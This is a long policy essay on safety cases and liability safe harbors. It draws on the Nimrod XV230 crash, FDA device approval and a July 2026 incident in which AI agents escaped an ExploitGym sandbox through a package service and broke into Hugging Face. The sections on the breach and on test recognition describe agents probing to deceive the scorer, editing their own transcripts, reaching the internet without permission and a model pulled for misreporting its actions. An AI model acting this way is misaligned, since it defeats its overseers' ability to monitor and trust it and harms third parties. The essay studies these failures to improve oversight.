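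Suppose, with invented figures, that a fire needs both leaking fuel and exposed hot metal. Records show that fuel leaks into the compartment on one flight in 1,000, and engineers think the metal is exposed on one flight in 1,000. They multiply the two and put the risk at one in a million. But if the pipe's insulation has a gap by design, the metal is exposed on every flight and the risk is one in 1,000. The estimate is then 1,000 times too low because the engineers wrongly assumed the metal was rarely exposed, even though the leak records and the multiplication are correct.

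Kelly (2011), a safety engineer at the University of York, argues for safety cases partly because reviewers can challenge assumptions only if they are written down, and partly because developers know more about their products than regulators do. But many safety cases leave their assumptions unstated, according to *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*.

Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in the 1960s. The best-known expansion of their use came after Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, was destroyed in July 1988, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, recommended that the operator of every offshore installation submit a safety case to the regulator, and this became law in 1992. Operators had to explain how they would control the major hazards on their own installations, as well as follow general rules. The Ministry of Defence made safety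 cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002.

### The fire on XV230

XV230 entered service in 1969 with a duct that carried very hot air through the lower fuselage. The manufacturer added another hot duct around 1979 and permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment around 1989. Together, these changes meant that fuel could reach pipes as hot as about 400 degrees, in a compartment the crew could not get to and that had no automatic fire suppression.

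In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, Haddon-Cave (2013) says the first warnings came within 90 seconds of the end of a refuelling. Six minutes after the first fire warning, a Harrier pilot saw the Nimrod explode. Investigators had little wreckage to examine, but Haddon-Cave thought the most likely cause was fuel that overflowed during the refuelling and ignited on a hot duct.

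Nimrods had leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s, and people had come to regard the leaks as normal. In November 2004, while the safety case was still unfinished, a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave said this should have been a "wake up call".

### How three organisations came to approve it

The safety case ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to Pennington's *Normalisation of Deviance*. BAE did the first two phases and the ministry's Nimrod project team did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

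BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", according to the review's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. Hazard H73, the fire hazard from the hot ducts, was both open and unclassified. Under the Ministry of Defence's guidance, *SMP11. Hazard Log*, a log should record how each hazard was evaluated, and either a recommendation for further action or the reason the remaining risk is acceptable. For many of the open hazards, BAE gave only a vague recommendation of further work.

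At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the work, and deliberately did not tell the ministry how many hazards it had left open. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), the company apologised and accepted "full responsibility" for failings in its procedures.

The project team could have found the gaps by reading BAE's reports carefully, but it did not. It had put a fairly junior person in charge of the safety case with too little supervision, and it approved BAE's work. It then had to rate the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable".

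QinetiQ sent someone who had not been properly briefed to the critical handover meeting, and later approved BAE's work without having read any of the reports. A signature can commit the signatory to very little. Under a ministry procedure published by the UK government, someone who "agrees" a safety case report confirms only that it fairly represents the situation "within the scope of knowledge of the signatory", which is easier to confirm the less the signatory knows.

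### What went wrong, and what an exemption would change

The Nimrod's 30 years of successful flying were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. The people involved widely assumed that this record showed the aircraft was safe, but a fleet with a 2% chance each year of a fire like this one would still have a 55% chance of going 30 years without one. The aircraft had also changed. It had carried its permanent refuelling equipment for only about 12 years when work on the safety case began, and the air force had recently been using it more heavily.

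An exemption from liability would make such assumptions more tempting. The Nimrod's engineers were complacent, but they had little to gain from believing the aircraft was safe. An AI developer that could save hundreds of millions of dollars would have a strong reason to treat the record of its earlier models as proof the next one was safe.

A liability exemption would also increase the reward for finishing the safety case. BAE was selling a safety case, and its part of the job ended when the customer accepted the document. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, says that consultants often made safety cases long to justify their invoices and to give the documents a "thud factor". BAE's fee was small compared with what an exemption could be worth to a frontier developer.

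A weak argument is harder to find in a long safety case. A reviewer who has 40 hours to read 6,000 pages can spend only 24 seconds on each. Haddon-Cave found that military safety cases gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, so even a diligent reader might not notice which pages mattered. *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), a discussion among safety engineers, describes the temptation to accept a safety case because honest people have plainly worked hard on it. A regulator could discourage padding by limiting the length and requiring the developer to put the worst hazards first. It could also require a list of every unresolved hazard on the first page, where BAE would have had to disclose H73 or lie about it.

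Whether an exemption would make reviewers careless depends largely on who hires them. If developers could choose their own auditors under Aguirre's scheme, lenient auditors would attract more business. The government could prevent this by assigning the auditors itself.

An exemption might make companies less likely to neglect their safety cases. Between 2000 and 2005 the ministry's logistics organisation was trying to cut its costs by 20%. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the review, found that the project team's leaders neglected the safety case because they were preoccupied with savings and reorganisation. Executives at an AI company would be less likely to neglect a document worth hundreds of millions of dollars. But they would be paying their staff to win approval, and someone who found a serious fault a week before the deadline would be unwelcome.

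The Nimrod also complicates the arithmetic of padding a safety case, which assumes that the firm knows its work is poor. BAE's managers knew about the open hazards, so a large enough penalty might have made them speak up. The penalty would have had less effect on the project team, which apparently believed that the aircraft was safe and so would not have expected to be punished.

Engineers have long known that fuel near hot pipes is dangerous, so a competent person who read the entry for H73 and looked at the aircraft would have seen the problem. Reviewers of AI models have little established knowledge of this kind to rely on, unlike aircraft engineers or reactor inspectors.

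### From safety cases to "Risk Cases"

By his own count, Haddon-Cave made 84 recommendations, and the government accepted almost all of them. It also set up the Military Aviation Authority to oversee the safety of military aircraft.

He wanted the ministry to keep safety cases but rename them "Risk Cases", so that the people writing them would set out to manage risks instead of assuming the aircraft were safe. He said they should be short and easy to understand, with a single register of risks for each type of aircraft. He also wanted the people who flew and maintained the aircraft to have a major role in writing them. Nobody at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrods' home base, had helped with the original safety case, and very few people there knew it existed.

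In 2001, the year BAE started work, Lord Cullen reported on a fatal train crash at Ladbroke Grove in London. He had heard that railway companies relied too much on consultants to write their safety cases, and that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" without checking what was happening in practice. The ministry made safety cases compulsory for its aircraft the following year and repeated both mistakes.

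Haddon-Cave also wanted the armed forces and their regulator to write risk cases instead of paying manufacturers to do it. That made sense for the air force, whose crews could die if the work was bad. The same change would help less with AI, because developers already write their own safety cases and most of the people a catastrophe would injure don't work for them.

### Looking for evidence that a system is safe

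Haddon-Cave blamed the ministry's use of safety cases, but other critics think the method itself encourages mistakes. Nancy Leveson, an engineering professor at MIT, has argued since at least 2011 that safety cases invite confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2016) also points out that regulators differ greatly in the evidence they want before they certify a dangerous system.

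An engineer who had to show that fuel leaks were under control would count how many the mechanics had repaired. If a second engineer had to use the same records to work out how the aircraft could catch fire, he would ask where the fuel went before the repairs. Both may be honest and competent, but only the second is likely to examine the hot pipe.

The regulator may have the same difficulty. In *NYTimes* (2014), a thread on the same engineers' mailing list, the safety researcher Andrew Rae summarises Leveson's concern that regulators adopt the outlook of the people presenting the evidence instead of trying to prove them wrong. That seems a particular danger in AI, where a reviewer may need the developer's help to understand the model at all.

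In her slides *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, Leveson also complains that safety work often starts too late and concentrates on compliance. The Nimrod safety case is an extreme example of a late start, since BAE began it more than 30 years after the first aircraft entered service. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who study safety cases, reply that engineers don't always write them at the end of development, but accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk.

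*Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) uses the term "probative blindness" for a broader problem, which is that safety work can reassure people without good reason. A review that would reach the same conclusion whether or not the system was dangerous cannot reveal a danger, however long it takes. QinetiQ's approval of the Nimrod safety case was an extreme example, because the person who gave it had not read the reports and so nothing in them could have affected the decision.

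A made-up example shows why this matters to anyone who relies on the approval. Suppose one system in five is dangerous. One reviewer rejects 80% of the dangerous systems and approves all the safe ones, while another approves everything.

| Reviewer | Systems approved out of 100 | Dangerous systems among them | Chance that an approved system is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects 80% of dangerous systems | 84 | 4 | 4.8% |
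| Approves everything | 100 | 20 | 20% |

The second reviewer has told the public nothing, but the two approvals look identical and would have the same legal effect under a liability exemption. The second approval might also do some harm if people took fewer precautions because they believed someone had checked.

### Whether safety cases prevent accidents

Haddon-Cave still called safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. Defenders of the method argue that it works if somebody independent challenges the argument, and a later Nimrod provides some support. In September 2010 staff at the ministry, the customer, were checking BAE's safety case for the MRA4, the aircraft meant to replace XV230's generation. They found a hot-air pipe too close to an uninsulated fuel line, according to a press report copied to an aviation forum under the title *Nimrod MRA.4*. This was much the same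 danger as on XV230. It is only one example, though, and after 14 deaths the staff knew what to look for.

Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at the University of Bielefeld, doubts that confirmation bias is as serious as Leveson thinks. In the *NYTimes* thread he asks why it does not affect the engineers who approve designs in American civil aviation, many of whom work for the manufacturers. Another contribution to *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* reports that some companies submit the same evidence for the same equipment under both systems, and that assessors seem to treat it the same way. These are the impressions of experienced people, and nobody in the exchange says how many approvals were mistaken.

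Defenders and critics of safety cases may agree more than they seem to. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists a criticism from the law professor Rena Steinzor that a safety case is only as useful as the culture of the regulator behind it. If she is right, a country that adopts safety cases can get the benefits only if its inspectors have the time and expertise to argue with companies and the authority to refuse them.

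There is little direct evidence on whether safety cases work. Habli and colleagues write that for most safety activities, including safety cases, nobody has established whether they are effective or worth their cost. Britain's offshore record is hard to interpret because, after Piper Alpha, the government both required safety cases and moved responsibility for offshore safety from the energy department to the Health and Safety Executive. Either change could explain any improvement in safety.

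Major accidents are also too rare to show quickly whether safety cases work. Suppose an industry has one every ten years on average, and safety cases would halve that rate. The chance of a decade without an accident would rise from 37% to 61%, so an accident-free decade would be only mild evidence that safety cases worked.

A regulator could find out much sooner how well its reviewers catch faults by testing them. It could take real safety cases, insert serious faults such as an unsupported assumption or a hazard wrongly marked as resolved, and mix the altered cases in with the reviewers' ordinary work. If reviewers found only three of 20 planted faults, the regulator would know that its approvals meant little, and it would have a rough estimate of how often reviewers catch a padded safety case.

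## Safety documents at AI laboratories and the July 2026 Hugging Face breach

Frontier AI developers already publish long documents about the safety of their models, but it would be too early for a legislature to accept them as grounds for an exemption from strict liability. Most of these documents report test results or make promises without arguing that a system is safe. The developer also chooses the tests, interprets the results and can rewrite the promises.

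In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment that the company believed was secure and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. OpenAI had failed to act on several warnings in the previous two months. A safety case might have led somebody to act on those warnings, but only if the people writing it had heard about them.

### What developers publish

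A system card accompanies a new model and reports the results of the developer's tests. A safety framework states in advance what the developer will do if its models become dangerous in particular ways. A risk report assesses the danger from the developer's models and how far its safeguards reduce that danger.

OpenAI's framework has two thresholds, which OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm worse, and the company must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model with "Critical" capability could open up new routes, and the company needs safeguards while it is still developing the model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes other typical contents, such as conditions for halting development and tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities. (METR is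 a non-profit that tests frontier models.)

These frameworks now have some legal uses. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026) to show how its practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice. The framework's risk assessments cover models that OpenAI has released, but only some of those it uses internally. The model that did most of the damage in the July breach was never intended for release.

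A system card can report that a model passed 30 tests without explaining why passing them would make it safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed requiring developers to give that explanation before they develop or deploy a system. The explanation also has to specify the conditions of use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) limits a safety case to deployment "in a given context". A good argument that a chatbot is safe with its safeguards on may not apply to the same model with them off.

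### OpenAI's call for safety cases

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI called for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever scores well. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

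The guidelines would address several failings in the Nimrod safety case. According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on a Chinese financial news site, another employee must look for weaknesses in the argument and write a dissenting report, which the training team must answer. Senior leaders then review the safety case, and each can veto the run. If somebody later finds a problem that could invalidate the argument, such as a new security flaw, the company must start a plan to pause every affected run.

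However, everyone with a veto works for OpenAI. A chief scientist who stops a training run delays his own company's product, and the author of a dissenting report may later need the training team's goodwill. The guidelines would let auditors verify the safety case, but the company would still decide whether to proceed.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the deployment of models inside or outside the company. By November, OpenAI also required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

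Internal checks can lead to expensive decisions. In September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to act without permission. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, praised the company for saying so publicly. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model would not have been good for users, so the company also had a commercial reason to cancel the release. OpenAI would have less reason to hold back a model that pleased its customers but endangered other people.

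### From a low score to a safe release

Suppose a developer gives a new model 100 hacking tasks and the model completes only five. In its safety case, the developer concludes that the model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack and is therefore safe to release.

The first conclusion depends on the tasks resembling real attacks. A developer that wanted an exemption could choose tasks its model was bad at. An honest developer can also choose the wrong tests, because it has to guess how a new kind of model will fail. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that appeared when staff used a model built for long tasks. The company's existing tests had missed these failures, so it paused access and wrote new tests.

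The conclusion also assumes that testing revealed everything the model could do. If a model has a 2% chance of completing a certain attack on each attempt, a tester who tries once will almost always see it fail, but an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. A developer that pays for more test attempts is therefore more likely to find evidence against its own exemption.

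Testing agents one at a time can miss what several could do together. An agent is a copy of a model that works on a task with tools such as a web browser. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents in the July breach together reached milestones that none could have reached alone.

Broken tests can make a model look weaker than it is. ExploitGym, the hacking test OpenAI was running in July, has 898 tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), there were 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the breach, and METR found that errors had made some tasks impossible. If all 198 were impossible, a perfect model would score 78%, and a developer could present the missing 22 points as a limit on the model's ability.

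A score can also depend on how the testers count. METR gave three figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and warned that they were not robust. Such figures can differ because of how testers treat cheating. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 tasks properly, cheats on 20 and fails the other 40. It scores 60% if cheating counts as success, 40% if it counts as failure and 50% if the testers leave those tasks out. A developer that had promised extra safeguards above 45% would have an incentive to count cheating as failure.

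Releasing the model may be unsafe even if it lacks the ability to hack, because a customer could give it better tools or it could be dangerous in other ways.

The model may also behave very differently under different conditions. After the breach, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise computer systems during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions, but OpenAI had been running its tests without those protections. A safety case based on the lower rate could have been accurate about ChatGPT and still left out the danger inside the company.

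A common measure would make models easier to compare and give developers less freedom to choose their tests. In November OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how capable models could become before developers had shown that their safeguards were good enough. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that one measure would be perplexity, which reflects how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. But perplexity measures general ability, so it would not show whether a model was likely to break out of a test.

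### Models that recognize tests

A test of behaviour is useful only if the model behaves the same way in ordinary use. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported an experiment in training models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. Across 26 evaluations, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's written reasoning often showed that it recognised the tests, which the researchers found made covert actions less common. They could not rule out that this recognition explained part of the improvement.

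Suppose, to use invented figures, that a model breaks the rules 1% of the time when it recognizes a test and 10% of the time otherwise. If it recognizes 80% of the tests, the developer measures a rate of 2.8%. Further training raises recognition to 95%, and the measured rate falls to about 1.5%. The developer could honestly report that it had nearly halved the problem, although customers would still see the model break the rules 10% of the time.

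OpenAI's September guidelines recommend tracking how often models recognize tests and setting a level at which work must stop. According to The Indian Express, they also recommend hiding a model's reasoning from the automated graders used in training. Otherwise, training might teach the model to write reasoning that looks innocent.

Recognizing a test does not always improve a model's behaviour. In July the agents' reasoning contained many guesses about how ExploitGym would score them. Many already had the answer to their task but kept looking for a way to deceive the scorer, because they expected it to check whether they had found the answer legitimately, though OpenAI's version did not.

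Some agents also worked out how to alter the records of what they had done. METR found small alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Other industries do not have this problem, because the equipment they inspect, such as a fuel pipe on a Nimrod aircraft, cannot edit its own maintenance log. OpenAI now recommends storing transcripts where agents cannot change them.

### Rules that developers write for themselves

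Thresholds can be as open to interpretation as scores. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it treated as having High cybersecurity capability. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law by leaving out safeguards that the company's own framework required. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also operate independently for long periods, and that it believed this model could not. The company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report it published with the model.

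OpenAI may have been right about what it originally meant. But if an exemption had depended on the framework, the company would have been interpreting an unclear condition in its own favour, in a document it published alongside the product.

Developers can also change the conditions. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and dropped a promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. A clause in OpenAI's framework, quoted by AiNews, allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

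These changes are understandable, since a developer that stops alone may lose customers to a less careful one. But allowing them in a liability exemption would do serious harm. If the law protected every developer that followed its own policy, one company's decision to weaken its safeguards could lower the standard for the others.

Freezing the policies would also block revisions that make them stricter. After the breach, OpenAI began to rewrite its framework and tightened the controls on its research systems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). A legislature could let developers strengthen their rules at any time but require a regulator's consent to weaken them. The regulator would then have to decide whether a change weakened the rules or only clarified them, and the Codex dispute suggests this would not always be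 easy.

### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. It had switched off some safeguards so that they would not hide the models' abilities. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and could install software through an internal package service connected to the internet. OpenAI expected the service to provide only software packages and expected agents on separate tasks to stay isolated from one another.

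Both assumptions were wrong. Agents used the package service to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August shows how many chances the company had to notice this.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Leaders handling the July outage remain unaware of the message board |
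| 27 June | A security tool detects suspicious activity, which staff trace to ExploitGym agents | On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The package service fails, and investigators find that an intruder has had administrator control of it | OpenAI takes the service offline and blocks the routes it has found |
| 7–8 July | Agents find another way to reach the internet | OpenAI has just restarted the tests |
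| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | OpenAI does not notice |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | OpenAI does not yet know that its agents were responsible |
| 19–21 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate | It makes the connection on 20 July and discloses its role the next day |

The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, of which about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. Some agents recognized that the attack was wrong and refused to take part.

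OpenAI discovered its own role partly by accident. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that, after its internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

OpenAI already had software that reads a model's reasoning for signs of trouble, but it was not running it on these tests. When OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through an improved version, the software raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the breach, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. But OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring, so a September incident was a fairer test. A model in training reached the internet through a different gap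 in its isolation. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and somebody was reviewing the alert three minutes later.

### Whether a safety case would have caught the error

A safety case written in April would probably have passed. Its main claim would have been that agents could not escape the sandbox, which OpenAI had "tested and validated". The agents escaped by combining previously unknown flaws in the package service.

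A good reviewer might still have asked what would happen if the sandbox failed. Suppose there was a 5% chance of an escape, and monitoring would have missed one escape in ten. If the two failures were independent, the chance of an unnoticed escape would have been 0.5% with monitoring and 5% without it. The reviewer could have seen that OpenAI should switch the monitoring on without finding the flaw in the package service.

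When the tests restarted on 7 July, the argument that the sandbox isolated the agents was much weaker. Staff had seen agents on the internet in May, a security tool had raised an alert in June, and investigators had just found a serious compromise of the package service. Anyone required to sign a statement that the agents were isolated would have had to explain these events. OpenAI repaired the flaws it had found, but the agents found another.

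This is the best argument for a safety case at OpenAI. A safety case would have given somebody the job of comparing each incident with the assumptions behind the tests. But that person would have needed to know about the message board, and the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a company that had many of the facts and failed to act on them, and a longer document might not have changed that.

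A simple rule about stopping might have done more. OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June the people on call seem to have looked for a reason to stop, whereas under this rule they would have been expected to pause by default.

Some safety cases would not have covered these tests either. A safety case for the public version of ChatGPT would have left out an unreleased model with reduced safeguards. Any exemption should therefore state whether it applies to training, testing and internal use, and the developer should have to provide separate evidence for each.

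### What OpenAI would have owed

The breach would probably not have triggered strict liability under the ARCH Act. Nobody died, and replacing credentials and rebuilding servers is unlikely to have cost close to $1bn. That cost would count towards the twelve-month total for OpenAI's models only if a court accepted it as property damage. Even if a court classed the platform as critical infrastructure, Hugging Face would have to show a "significant disruption", but most of the known harm came from agents getting into systems and copying information.

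Hugging Face could sue for negligence, and the evidence would be unusually good. OpenAI had received warnings and had monitoring software it was not using, and it has published a detailed account of both. OpenAI could answer that the agents had exploited unknown flaws and that it had repaired the ones it knew about. A jury might accept this defense for the events of May but find it harder to accept for those of July.

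Officials can also act without waiting for a catastrophe. Axios reported in August that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI over the breach and that other states had asked the company to preserve its documents.

Under Aguirre's scheme, OpenAI would be strictly liable for any amount of harm if the model was autonomous, general and expert enough, even though OpenAI had not released it. But if a reviewer had already approved a safety case based on the sandbox, OpenAI would have been liable only for negligence when the sandbox failed.

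### The case for keeping records

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that better documentation would make AI safer and save responsible developers money, because a developer that can prove it took care is less likely to lose a negligence case. The paper cites research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers said that good records of how a company manages risk could reduce its liability and help it get insurance. This research is useful evidence of what such people look for, but it does not measure how much any company saved.

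Voluntary standards can also acquire legal force. In a 1932 case that Kierans and colleagues discuss, a court found a tugboat's owner at fault for not carrying a working radio receiver, although most tugboats had none. A receiver was cheap compared with the cargo it could have saved. By the same reasoning, a court could find that a developer should have monitored its tests even if no other developer did so.

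The argument is weaker under strict liability. The ARCH Act would make a developer pay for a catastrophe however good its records were, so the records would save it money only by helping to prevent the catastrophe or by reducing any extra damages for misconduct. A safe harbor would again reward developers for documentation and tempt them to pad it.

Kierans and colleagues recognize that paperwork can replace safety. They cite a study of Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found that formal compliance hid "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts. They want developers to record the risks they accepted and why. Such records would be harder to copy from another company's report. They would also give claimants better evidence, which some developers would rather not create for the reasons the chatbot lawsuits suggest.

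### Who checks the developer

The METR report shows what outsiders can contribute. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They examined more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts. When they complained that the data was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and gave them more data.

OpenAI also limited the investigation to what the agents did, excluding the company's own investigation and planned repairs. It therefore provides little evidence about why OpenAI did not act on the warnings, which is what a court hearing a negligence claim would most want to know. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, although METR could state whether anything important was missing. METR took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. There was too much material for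 three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and its investigators worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. They say this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but that they stand by their conclusions. There is no reason to doubt them, but the next evaluator may be less honest about the same pressure.

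METR has since called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations into the worst incidents, and to have access to the models and their training data. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results.

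OpenAI has moved some way towards this. In November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations to assess its models from inside the company. Apollo's team of six will spend four months examining whether models might secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice. OpenAI may ask Apollo to leave confidential material out of its reports, but it may not ask for a finding to be left out merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo can report that OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

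These are better terms than most evaluators have had. But thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that they fall short of Altman's September pledge to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI made the agreements voluntarily, and the first phase is a pilot.

Ramakrishnan worries about how much evaluators depend on developers and wants the law to empower government bodies or "credibly neutral third-party experts" to ensure that developers investigate and reduce their risks. Such experts would still need developers' help to understand unfamiliar models, and many would still come from the same small profession. But they could write a harsh report without worrying that the company would deny them future access.

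## Approved medical devices: a legal shield earned through a regulator's file

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can keep a high-risk medical device off the market until it has examined the evidence. No American agency has that power over frontier AI. If a device passes the FDA's strictest review, its maker also gets a safe harbor. Patients injured by the device usually can't sue the maker under state law, even for negligence.

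The rule is easiest to defend when the FDA has studied the device closely. But companies can change an approved device dozens of times, often without testing the new version on patients, and keep the legal protection. After a wire in Medtronic's heart defibrillators turned out to break too often, judges dismissed hundreds of patients' claims.

### Two routes to the market

Before 1976, a company could sell a new device without federal approval. Between 1970 and 1974, about 2.2 million American women used the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device placed in the womb. By mid-1975 it had been linked to 16 deaths. Congress responded with the Medical Device Amendments of 1976.

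Under this law, the riskiest new devices, such as replacement heart valves, need premarket approval. The maker submits every study of the device that it knows or should know about, along with the design, manufacturing methods and proposed label. The FDA approves the device only if it finds a "reasonable assurance" that it is safe and effective.

The lighter route is called 510(k), after a section of the law. Congress let devices already on sale in 1976 stay on the market until the FDA could review them. It also let in new devices that were "substantially equivalent" to the old ones, so that the makers of the old devices would not have the market to themselves. A new device could therefore qualify by resembling an old one that the FDA had not reviewed.

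| | Premarket approval | 510(k) |
|---|---|---|
| What the maker must show | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness | Substantial equivalence to a device already on sale |
| Average FDA review, from 1987 testimony | 1,200 hours | 20 hours |
| Devices let onto the market in 2005 | 32 | 3,148 |
| Injury suits under state law | Mostly barred | Mostly allowed |

### Why Lohr could sue and Riegel could not

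The last row of the table comes from two cases against Medtronic. The central issue in both was a clause in the 1976 law that stops states from imposing device safety requirements that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. Medtronic argued that a lawsuit could impose such a requirement. If a jury decides that a catheter's wall is too thin, for example, the company must thicken the wall or keep paying damages.

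Lora Lohr's pacemaker failed in 1990, and she needed emergency surgery. Her doctor blamed the lead, the wire that connects a pacemaker to the heart. Medtronic had brought this lead to market through the FDA's 510(k) process in less than two months. In *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court let her sue. The FDA had found only that the lead was equivalent to older ones and had not required any particular design, so a jury could find fault with the design without contradicting the agency. The FDA had also told Medtronic that its letter clearing the lead was not an official approval of the device.

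Charles Riegel was injured in 1996 when a Medtronic balloon catheter burst in his coronary artery. His doctor had inflated it to 10 atmospheres, although the label set a limit of eight and warned against using it in arteries like his. In *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008), eight of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices held that his claims were barred. The FDA had given that specific design premarket approval, and Medtronic could not significantly change it without permission, so a jury that demanded a different design would be adding to the federal requirements.

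Patients can still sue if the maker broke the FDA's rules, for instance by selling a catheter with a thinner wall than the agency approved. But someone injured by a device the company built and labelled as approved usually has no claim. Congress gave vaccine makers similar protection but set up a fund for injured children, whereas the 1976 law provides no compensation for device patients.

This is a much stronger shield than the one in Aguirre's scheme, which would leave approved developers liable for negligence.

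### How a changed device keeps its protection

A company that wants to change an approved device in a way that affects safety or effectiveness must ask the FDA to approve a supplement to the original application. If the FDA approves it, the changed device also has premarket approval and the legal protection that comes with it.

Rome, Kramer and Kesselheim (2014), in *FDA approval of cardiac implantable electronic devices*, counted these supplements for pacemakers, defibrillators and similar implants. Between 1979 and 2012 the FDA approved 77 original applications and 5,829 supplements, with a median of 50 supplements per original. Thirty-seven percent of the supplements changed the device's design.

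They also looked more closely at 64 supplements approved between 2010 and 2012 in a category that often involves significant design changes. Only 15 of them, or 23%, included new clinical data. The other 49 had no new evidence from patients, though they may have included laboratory tests.

The pattern extends beyond heart implants. According to *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices*, 373 devices of all kinds approved between 2008 and 2019 received 10,776 supplements. About two-thirds were in the category companies use for manufacturing changes, and only 132 were in the category for changes that need substantial clinical data.

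A clinical trial can take years, so requiring one for every change would make patients wait for a longer-lasting battery or a repair to a known fault. The danger of not requiring one is that, as Rome and colleagues wrote in a passage quoted by Healio (2014), "minor design changes may accumulate over time". A device with 50 supplements, 37% of them design changes, has had about 18 design changes. If each raised the risk of failure by 5%, a reviewer who compared each version only with the one before might accept every change, but the final version would be nearly two and a half times as likely to fail as the original.

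### The Sprint Fidelis lead

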